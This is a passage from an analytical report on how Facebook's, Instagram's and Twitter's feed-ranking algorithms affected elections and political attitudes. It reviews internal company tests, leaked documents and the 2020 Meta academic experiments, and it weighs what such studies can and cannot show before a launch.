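The random assignment also let the researchers measure the effect on recipients' friends. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the assignments, they got values between about −0.18 and 0.17, so the actual result is only slightly outside the range produced by chance. They estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. If that is right, comparing recipients with non-recipients missed more than four-fifths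 of the effect.

The experiment included 61 million people, but its precision depended mostly on its smallest group, the 1% of users who saw no message. The researchers could match about a tenth of users to voting records, which left roughly 63,000 people in that group for comparison. If the true effect was 0.39 percentage points, the experiment had only about a 63% chance of detecting it.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and tested two parts of the message separately. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that 96% of users could see both a banner above the feed and stories within the feed about friends who had voted. Small groups got only the banner, only the stories, or neither. Among 15 million users matched to voting records in 13 states, turnout was 74.08% with both and 73.91% with neither, a difference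 of 0.17 percentage points that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 gave an estimate of 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

A technical problem made this result less precise. Facebook also sent phone notifications to people in the banner groups, and some opened the site only because of the notification. The researchers therefore could not limit the comparison to people who logged in. They used an intention-to-treat analysis, which included users who never saw a message. They estimated that the messages produced 90,000 extra voters directly and 180,000 through close friends. The interval for the direct effect runs from about 11,000 to 160,000.

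Neither experiment tested a ranking algorithm. A banner at the top of the page is much harder to miss than a post that moves up a few places. The 2012 stories are closer to what ranking does, but the researchers could not distinguish their separate effect, 0.10 points, from zero. They also found no sign that the stories affected recipients' friends. The totals combine supporters of all parties, so they are good evidence that Facebook could raise turnout, but not that it could do so for one side.

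Facebook tested a political change to the ranking itself in the months before the 2012 election. In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Eckles (2021) told a US Senate subcommittee about a routine experiment in which over a million randomly chosen Americans got a feed that ranked serious news from established outlets higher. Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher, had worked at Facebook, co-wrote the 2012 voting study, and was a consultant to Twitter when he testified. According to a preliminary analysis in a doctoral dissertation, the new feed increased political knowledge, changed some policy preferences and raised turnout, although it altered only a small fraction of the posts people saw. Among the known company records, this is probably the closest thing to an electoral test before a launch, but it deserves less confidence than the two voting studies because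 the analysis was preliminary.

### The 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reports that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and to staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

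The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text for 30. Four substantial comments, whatever their tone, therefore earned more points than a hundred likes. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected.

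According to a document described by the broadcaster KEYT, Facebook asked more than 69,000 users in five countries what they valued and found that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers for close friends better than it supports giving any comment 30 points.

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved, although people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

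Complaints about politics came from people who wrote posts professionally. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a post about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

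In an internal Facebook report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

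This is testimony, and party staff may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour. A frequently quoted rise of 43% in insults and threats on Spanish political pages is even weaker evidence, because the count starts in autumn 2017, before the change, and covers the crisis over Catalan independence. But parties in several countries and a publisher described the same effect, which makes the testimony hard to dismiss. It also concerns a change in what authors write, which an ordinary A/B test misses. Facebook could have looked for this effect by introducing the new weights in a few countries first and counting the parties' attack posts there.

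Turning off the ranking would not have been an obvious solution. Eckles describes a leaked preliminary analysis of a 2018 test in which Facebook gave some users a chronological feed. Those users saw much more spam and other content that was probably "bad", and hid many more posts. They also spent more time on Facebook and brought in more revenue. These effects may have been short-run, and could fade or reverse as people dropped friends and groups they no longer wanted to hear from.

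### Corrections for political content

Facebook's "integrity" teams, whose job was to reduce harmful content, proposed several changes to the ranking. The table lists the main ones that affected politics.

| Proposal | Period | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the reach of posts favoured by hyperactive users | 2017 | Adopted at a fifth of the proposed strength |
| Limit clickbait about politics more strictly than other clickbait | 2017–18 | Refused |
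| Stop rewarding posts for the reactions expected as people reshare them | 2019–20 | Adopted for civic and health posts and in a few countries; refused as a general rule |
| Give some emoji reactions, including "angry", less weight than others | 2019 | Refused |
| Give "angry" no weight | 2020 | Adopted |

The proposal on hyperactive users was meant to reduce their influence on the algorithm, since someone who reacts to 1,500 posts influences it far more than someone who reacts to 15. Facebook's data scientists found that the most active accounts were much more partisan than average, and that some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were automated or run by people working in shifts. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, objected on behalf of publishers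 with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%.

The dispute was partly about partisan balance. The US far right had a larger network of accounts and publishers than the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative material more. Facebook required policy, legal, marketing and public relations staff, as well as engineers, to approve each significant change of this kind. A former director who helped set up the process said it was a reasonable check on engineers whose own politics might influence the product. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team behind the proposal, left within the year, frustrated that executives thought so much about American politics. He said the same changes affected the left more in some other countries.

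The correction for reshares reduced "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that gave a post extra credit if the algorithm expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was willing to run a test, but according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

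The dispute over emoji reactions lasted longer. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that an "angry" reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero that September. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on false, toxic and low-quality political posts. Managers still refused that year to treat one emotion differently from another. Some staff had argued that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

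Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that the title of the Post's article exaggerates the role of anger, because all five new emoji had the same high weight. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, "love" would contribute about 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. Angry reactions were a small part of the total, but they were concentrated on the posts that Facebook least wanted to promote.

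After the September 2020 change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. They also found that users were no less active on Facebook, although managers had feared a drop. Some of the improvement may have come from other adjustments in the same revision. For instance, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes.

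A data scientist also discovered in 2019 that some of Facebook's protections barely worked. Facebook demoted suspect posts by cutting their scores, often by half. The average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. Testers therefore need to check where demoted posts appear in real feeds, not just whether their scores were cut correctly.

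### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook prepared temporary restrictions that staff called "break glass" measures. According to an internal review quoted by Mac and Frenkel in the New York Times, the company launched about 15 before the election and about 15 more in the days after it. Most made existing processes more aggressive, for instance by lowering the level of suspicion at which Facebook acted against a post. From the Wednesday to the Saturday after the vote, posts implying fraud still made up around 10% of civic content and 1–2% of everything Americans viewed on Facebook.

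Facebook withdrew many of the safeguards by mid-December, Fortune (2021) reported, and early that month it disbanded the 300-person team that monitored abuse around elections. On 6 January 2021 a crowd attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the election result. Users reported posts for inciting violence about seven times as often that day as in the previous week, according to a document cited in Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook then brought back several measures, including one that cut the maximum weight of live video from 600 to 60.

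Some employees believed that withdrawing the safeguards had contributed to the anger behind the attack. The timing alone does not prove this, since President Trump and others were also urging people to reject the result. To test it, Facebook would have had to keep the measures in place for a random group of users through January. It had tested other safety measures in a similar way, by switching them off for some users, who then saw more misinformation and more low-quality and shocking posts. That is good evidence that such measures change what people see, but it does not show whether they affect behavior.

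Rosen (2021) replied publicly in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the temporary measures were a small part of a strategy that ran until the inauguration, and that those who broke the law were responsible for the attack. In a memo to its staff, Facebook defended the measures as a response to specific and unusual signals during a contentious election in a pandemic. Fortune's account is partly compatible with Rosen's, because some arrangements, such as the election war room, stayed in place until after the inauguration.

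Facebook changed around 30 settings within weeks, when voters were paying most attention, and then reversed many of them. This complicates testing before launch, because a test of the feed's ordinary settings would not have covered the changes or the reversals. The changes also overlapped with academic experiments on the feed, and the overlap later led to a dispute about the experiments' results.

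### Twitter's holdout group

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed and added 1% of new accounts to this holdout group. By 2020 the group had nearly two million daily users. Twitter created it to monitor and improve the ranking, and engineers routinely checked new models against data from its members before deciding what to deploy. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used it to study politics, comparing it with a group four times as large that had the ranked feed.

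The researchers found 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries and recorded who saw their tweets between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They left out plain retweets and counted only views from the legislator's own country. For each day, they counted the users in each group who saw at least one tweet from a party, divided the ranked group's count by four, and computed amplification from the two figures. The table compares the largest mainstream parties of the left and right and gives percentages for the two countries where the gap was widest.

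| Country | Left | Right | More amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals (43%) | Conservatives (167%) | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour (112%) | Conservatives (176%) | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialist Workers' Party | People's Party | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
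| Germany | Social Democrats | CDU/CSU | No significant difference |

Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but it gave the Conservatives an advantage over their main rivals of about 87% in Canada and 30% in the United Kingdom. Excluding ministers and leading opposition figures did not change the pattern in those two countries. The algorithm did not consistently favour governments or oppositions. Some individual politicians gained up to 400% in reach, while others reached fewer people than they would have in a chronological feed.

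Far-left and far-right parties, including the AfD in Germany, generally gained less than moderate ones. In January 2025, by contrast, the AfD had far more than its share of the feeds of two test accounts run by Prama and colleagues. The two studies used different methods, so the difference doesn't measure how much the algorithm changed, but it does make the 2020 finding a poor guide to X today.

To study news, Huszár and colleagues examined about 100 million tweets linking to articles from outlets that Americans read. They used two independent ratings of the outlets' politics because co-workers at Twitter had objected to relying on one. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the most left-wing outlets gained 10.5%, noticeably less than most other groups. The two sets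 of ratings differ most on the left. The opinion pages of the New York Times, for instance, are "Left" in one and "Neutral" in the other.

The percentages for news are much smaller than those for politicians, perhaps partly because of how the researchers counted. They recorded whether a user saw at least one link from any outlet in a category in a day. If 80% of users with a chronological feed see such a link, amplification cannot exceed 25%, however strongly the algorithm favours that category.

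Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently and left the cause to further research. When Twitter announced the results in October 2021, it also said that it knew what was happening but not why, and that it needed a "root cause analysis" before deciding whether to change anything. It argued that amplification is a problem only if the algorithm's design, rather than the way people interact with it, produces preferential treatment. That distinction is hard to maintain when the design consists largely of predictions about how people will interact. Efstratiou and colleagues' evidence about provocative posts and Musk's attention comes from 2023, when Musk already owned the company, so it can't establish why the right gained more in 2020.

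Researchers also disagree about what the holdout measures. Huszár and colleagues expected spillover between the two groups to make their figures understate the effect of ranking. Eckles is less sure, because politicians and their staff had adapted their tweets to an audience almost entirely on the ranked feed. They would post differently if everyone had a chronological feed, and he would not be surprised if key results then disappeared or reversed. The holdout therefore gives a good estimate of how ranking affected the tweets politicians actually wrote, but not of what Twitter would look like if nobody had a ranked feed.

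The narrower estimate is still useful for a test before launch. It required only Twitter's own logs and public lists of legislators, and a company could calculate it during an ordinary A/B test. Twitter's researchers had the idea in November 2019, more than three years after ranking began, and the public saw the results almost two years later.

### The companies' replies and the gaps in the record

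Facebook did not deny that the leaked documents were real. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but the company's researchers had claimed only that the change rewarded angrier posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the company had decided that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. With that decision, Facebook came close to accepting what its data scientists had argued two years earlier.

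Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had approved some changes and had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the rest. Some of the rejected proposals may have been poor, so the refusals do not prove him wrong. But outsiders cannot judge this, because they rarely have the test results the managers saw.

Gizmodo, which published many of the documents on ranking, called them unfiltered but fragmented. Staff often wrote them to win support for a proposal, and the quoted passages usually lack sample sizes and confidence intervals. In one well-known example, a 2016 presentation stated that Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. If this means that 64% of new members arrived by clicking a recommendation, the tools' real effect may be smaller, because some of those members might have found the groups anyway.

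Companies can decide what appears in the research they publish. Twitter's policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper by Huszár and colleagues. The researchers say that no one asked for changes and that, to their knowledge, Twitter had never refused to publish a paper, although it could have. They had also planned to study abuse and misinformation, but they put politics first because better outside data were available. Facebook's public statements were sometimes misleading. In 2017 it told Mashable that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much.

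The companies also chose what to measure. Apart from the voting studies and the 2012 news test, the known records contain little about how people voted or how they felt about the other party, and researchers can't use the documents to study outcomes that nobody recorded.

Eckles warned that the reaction to such disclosures could leave the public knowing less. Much of the best evidence comes from experiments that the platforms ran on their own users, and laws or rhetoric could discourage those experiments. A company that expects newspapers to publish its internal findings can avoid embarrassment either by fixing the problem or by ending the tests.

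## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of the 2020 US election

Facebook's internal tests seldom measured political attitudes. In 2020 the company let outside academics measure them in experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. In the weeks around the presidential election, the researchers changed some people's feeds and paid others to stay off the platforms, and surveyed them before and after. Several of the changes greatly altered what people saw, but almost none had a measurable effect on political attitudes.

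### How the partnership worked

Academics and Meta researchers designed the studies together, with Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University as principal investigators. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. Meta covered the costs of that study but did not pay the academics. Nine of its academic authors disclosed other ties to the company, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

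Meta drew the samples, altered the feeds and supplied the records of what people viewed. It also used its own software to classify posts as political or not and users as liberal or conservative, and its researchers worked on the analysis code. A university archive stores the data, with identities removed, so that approved researchers can check the results.

The team registered its analysis plans publicly before it had the data. The plan for the deactivation experiment, dated 22 September 2020, listed the main outcomes, the subgroups and the threshold for statistical significance. Preregistration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting only those that changed, but it can't reveal questions that the partners never agreed to ask. Edelson (2023), in *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership, What's Next*, raised that concern about any arrangement in which a platform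 chooses who may study it. The project's independent evaluator called it "independence by permission", according to misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu's article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

### What people saw in their ordinary feeds

Before changing any feeds, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues measured what American adults were seeing on Facebook, using records covering 231 million monthly users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Only 6.9% of the median user's feed was about politics, which limits how much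 any change in ranking can affect a person's political reading.

An observational study of ideological segregation compared the political news that Facebook showed to people on the left and right with the news they engaged with. Edelson reports that misinformation was heavily concentrated on the right and that right-wing audiences engaged with it more. The algorithm also appeared to rank it higher for them. She describes a feedback loop in which the algorithm does what its designers trained it to do. Pages and groups were an especially strong source. But the study didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from people's choices of what to follow and click.

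Content from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly published misinformation made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw, according to *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). On Facebook, however, 23% of users received nearly 80% of it. Most of this exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026).

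During the election period, 49 deceptive networks, groups of accounts that misled people about who was behind them, reached at least 37 million American Facebook users. Three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, and ordinary users helped spread the networks' posts by resharing them. A test of whether a ranking algorithm resists manipulation therefore has to include how it treats reshares by ordinary users.

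### Experiments that changed the feed

The experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) came closest to switching off the ranking. It gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both apps and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The study found no measurable change in several political attitudes, including polarization.

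So the chronological feed was better on one property and worse on another. It also had the opposite effect on time spent from the chronological feed in Facebook's leaked 2018 test, perhaps because the two feeds contained different content.

A second three-month experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current events, although this may not apply to Facebook users in general. Polarization and individual political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment suggests that strictly limiting reshares removes real news along with false stories, so a launch test that measured only misinformation would miss the loss of real news.

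To study echo chambers, Nyhan and colleagues randomly chose half of 23,377 Facebook users and lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources in their feeds between 24 September and 23 December. The table shows the average make-up of the two groups' feeds.

| Source of content | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

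Like-minded content fell by 0.77 standard deviations (SD) (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.80). On an ordinary day, a user with the changed feed saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. Most of the replacements came from neutral sources, because few people follow accounts on the other side. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, and content from repeat publishers of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly. People partly resisted the change by becoming more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts that remained.

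The experiment did not significantly change any of the eight main attitudes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was within 0.03 SD of zero, and further tests ruled out effects larger than 0.1 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.1 SD would equal almost five years of growth. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

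The eighth outcome was how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. The estimated effect was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. If this effect is real, seeing fewer like-minded posts made people slightly more consistent partisans, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would hope.

Nyhan and colleagues had calculated in advance that a sample of about this size could detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in likely voters' choices. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that switched one voter in a hundred, enough to decide a close race.

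In a similar test over the same three months, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% in the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. This had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, polarization or trust in the media, even among people who had been seeing the most content from such sources. Rizoiu points out that the estimates for this group are less precise, and that the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts an average Facebook user saw each day.

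He also objects that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, so the experiment left undetected misinformation in the feed. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged. If election content was similar, the experiment left most of the impact of misleading posts in place.

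### Removing political advertisements

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election. It covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, campaign donations or opinions of the candidates, for Democrats or for Republicans. Parties had aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, who were already largely persuaded, often to raise money.

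A research brief published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the effect of an extra $1,000 of advertising at no more than 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise not have voted, and no more than 30 net votes once people who switched candidates are included. The brief concludes that the advertisements had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes, but the upper limit is too high to support that conclusion. If returns stayed constant, $1 million could have produced up to 30,000 net votes, more than Biden's winning margin in Georgia or Arizona. The true figure may well be near zero, but the experiment did not establish that.

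### Paying people to leave

The largest change was to have people stop using the apps. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Both groups had agreed to deactivate, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks away.

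Most people in the deactivation group stayed off the app as agreed. About 15 to 20% of the group used it on a given day during those five weeks, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for those who did not comply, so the estimates describe people whom the payment persuaded to leave. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means leaving the app lowered the outcome.

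| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization (SD) | −0.062 to 0.000 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Polarization on issues (SD) | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate (SD) | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge (SD) | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Turnout (percentage points) | within about ±1.6 | within about ±1.6 |
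| Net vote for Trump (percentage points) | −4.6 to −0.5 | −1.2 to 3.4 |

Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by an estimated 0.030 SD. Each reduction equals about a year and a half of the long-term rise, and the confidence intervals barely reach zero. The researchers do not count either result as significant, because they tested eight main outcomes on two platforms. With sixteen tests, chance alone will more often than not produce at least one result that meets the usual 5% threshold, so the registered plan required stronger evidence. Leaving Facebook for five weeks probably either had no effect on hostility between parties or reduced it slightly.

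The interval for turnout includes an effect four times as large as that of the 2010 Facebook voting message that showed friends' faces, even though the interval looks narrow.

Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the result narrowly failed the registered test for significance. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by an estimated 0.026, or 2.6 points of net support, and Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. If the effect is real, access to Facebook helped Trump, perhaps because his campaign used it better or because the posts people saw favoured him.

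One reason to doubt the estimated 2.6-point change in net votes is that opinions of Trump hardly moved. From that small movement, Allcott and colleagues would have expected a change of about 0.8 points. On the other hand, about a fifth of the control group reported voting differently from how they had intended in September, so some votes were open to influence. The researchers say the estimated effect is large enough to matter in a close election, but warn against applying it to people unlike their volunteers.

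Leaving Facebook also made people worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 SD. It may have made them slightly better at rejecting false stories, by 0.042 SD, though this result was not significant after adjustment. Averaging the knowledge measures hides both changes. A ranking change could likewise look harmless on a combined score while making people both less informed and less misinformed.

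The design could detect small effects. In a separate analysis of the same experiments, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. Leaving also reduced political participation, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.

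Deactivation removes friends, groups, advertisements and the ranking algorithm at once, and those who left Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. The results therefore show roughly how large the effect of Facebook as a whole is, but a new ranking formula could have a larger one. One formula might help a party and another might hurt it, even if having the app had almost no effect on average.

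### The emergency measures

During the experiments, Facebook was applying its "break glass" measures against election falsehoods. Bagchi and others argued in 2024 that this left unusually little untrustworthy content in the study's ranked feed. Rizoiu counts 63 measures from around early November, about twice the number in the internal review described earlier. Rizoiu also cites a re-analysis estimating that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%.

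The criticism matters most for the finding that a chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. If the measures removed 24% of such content from the ranked feed, that feed would otherwise have had 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as much. If they did not affect the chronological feed, it could have shown up to 32% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed while the measures were in place, and still no more than the ranked feed would show in normal times. The study therefore does not prove that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

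The criticism is weaker against the results on attitudes. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for those months, because the measures did not depend on which group a user was in. The deactivation experiment, which ended on election day, before most of the measures began by Rizoiu's dating, also found little change in polarization. But a cleaner ordinary feed leaves less for an experiment to remove, which may have reduced the effects in the three-month studies.

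Allcott and colleagues, who include Meta researchers, accept part of this criticism. They write that they do not know what the effects would have been in another year or outside an election, but they think their results are informative about the last weeks of prominent national campaigns. Meta defended the measures as a response to unusual conditions. That may justify using them, but it also supports the critics, because the results of a pre-launch test have to apply to the feed people will have after the launch.

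### Three months after years of use

Most participants had used Facebook for years. If the algorithm had already shaped their opinions, their friendships and the pages they followed, three months of a different feed might not undo that influence. Nyhan and colleagues agree that their experiment cannot capture the cumulative effect of earlier use, and they call for longer experiments and studies of new users. However, they found no sign that the effects differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook.

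That check is useful, but it would miss an influence that had taken hold within the first year or two, since most participants would already have felt it by 2020. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the team that later ran an experiment on X suspected something similar, that first exposure to an algorithm may have effects that persist after it is switched off.

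Small effects do not necessarily accumulate over time. If Facebook raised affective polarization by 0.031 SD every five weeks, it would add about 0.32 SD in a year, about fifteen times the measured growth nationwide. Either the true effect is smaller than the estimate, or it soon levels off, or something else offsets it, and five weeks of data are not enough to tell which.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content. They acknowledge that increasing it might raise polarization more than reducing it lowers it. Their results therefore offer little reassurance to a company about to launch a feed with more partisan content.

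### Effects the experiments could not detect

Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments do not measure spillover between users or changes in what authors write. The like-minded experiment changed the feeds of about 11,700 people, out of 231 million monthly users in the United States. A page with 100,000 followers would have had about five followers with changed feeds, too few to affect what it published.

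Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, builds his argument on this gap. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and over time the posts available to everyone change. He calls this a selection environment. On this view, an experiment can correctly find that a feed did not persuade its readers over three months, even if the same ranking makes public debate worse when applied to everyone for years.

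In an invented example, 30% of politicians' posts are attacks because attacks do well in the ranked feed, and only 20% would be if everyone had a chronological feed. If an experimenter gives 10,000 people a chronological feed, 30% of the posts available to them are still attacks, because politicians have not changed what they write. The experiment measures the effect of sorting those posts differently, but not the effect of the share of attacks falling to 20%.

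Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the size of this effect. But the partnership's own data contain evidence of a link between ranking and posting. Edelson notes that people with the ranked feed were more likely to post about politics and voting than people with the chronological one, even though they saw less political content. The party staff who told Facebook in 2019 that its algorithm had pushed them towards attacks described the same process among professionals. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook for many people at once could change what news outlets cover and how people get information, which their experiment could not measure.

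This objection can be pushed too far, because ranking may not affect the supply of posts. Such an effect is harder to observe than an effect on readers. To test for it, researchers would need to change the feed for a whole region or community and then count what people there write. Until someone does so, the null results are evidence against quick persuasion of individual users but provide little evidence about the wider effect.

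The volunteers also differed from other users. Of the 10.6 million people invited to the Facebook deactivation study, 19,857 ended up in the main sample, about one in 530. Those participants were more liberal and more engaged with political content than users in general. Weighting corrected for measured differences such as party and education, but not for unmeasured traits that made people willing to give up Facebook for $150.

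### Using the method before a launch

A company could run this kind of experiment before releasing a new algorithm by recruiting volunteers, randomly giving half of them the new feed, and comparing surveys and voting records after some months. The cost is modest for a firm of Meta's size. At the rates that Allcott and colleagues offered, payments to the main Facebook sample would have come to about $2 million if everyone had stayed off Facebook as agreed and answered every survey. An experiment on ranking would cost less per person, because nobody has to give up the platform.

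Time is a greater obstacle, because the feed experiments lasted three months, far longer than a typical A/B test. The academics published their first results in July 2023, almost three years after the election, and the study of untrustworthy sources followed in July 2026. A plan written in advance could shorten the analysis but not the months of exposure, so the method suits a major redesign better than a small change in ranking weights.

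Conditions can also change before anyone repeats a test. Meta has since ended fact-checking in the United States, and with it the system of strikes that identified untrustworthy sources. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested a safeguard that Meta can therefore no longer apply there. According to AdNews, they warned that exposure to content from such sources could now rise considerably. When the first papers appeared in 2023, Edelson noted that neither Meta nor any other platform had promised to allow similar research at the next election. She wanted Congress to require companies to open their data to vetted researchers, rather than leave the decision to the platforms.

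## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

Researchers can change what people see on social media without the platform's permission. They can pay users to choose a different feed setting, or ask them to install software that rearranges the feed on their own computers. Studies of both kinds have found political effects, unlike most of the 2020 experiments with Meta. The effects are small and vary between studies.

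### Two ways to change a feed from outside

Paying people to switch settings works only where a platform offers a choice. In 2023 X had a ranked For You tab and a Following tab that was still chronological, so researchers could randomly assign each volunteer to one tab, pay them to stay on it, and survey them before and after. This tests the platform's real algorithm, including any rules the company has not disclosed. But researchers can compare it only with an alternative the company provides, and they have to trust people to stay on their assigned tab.

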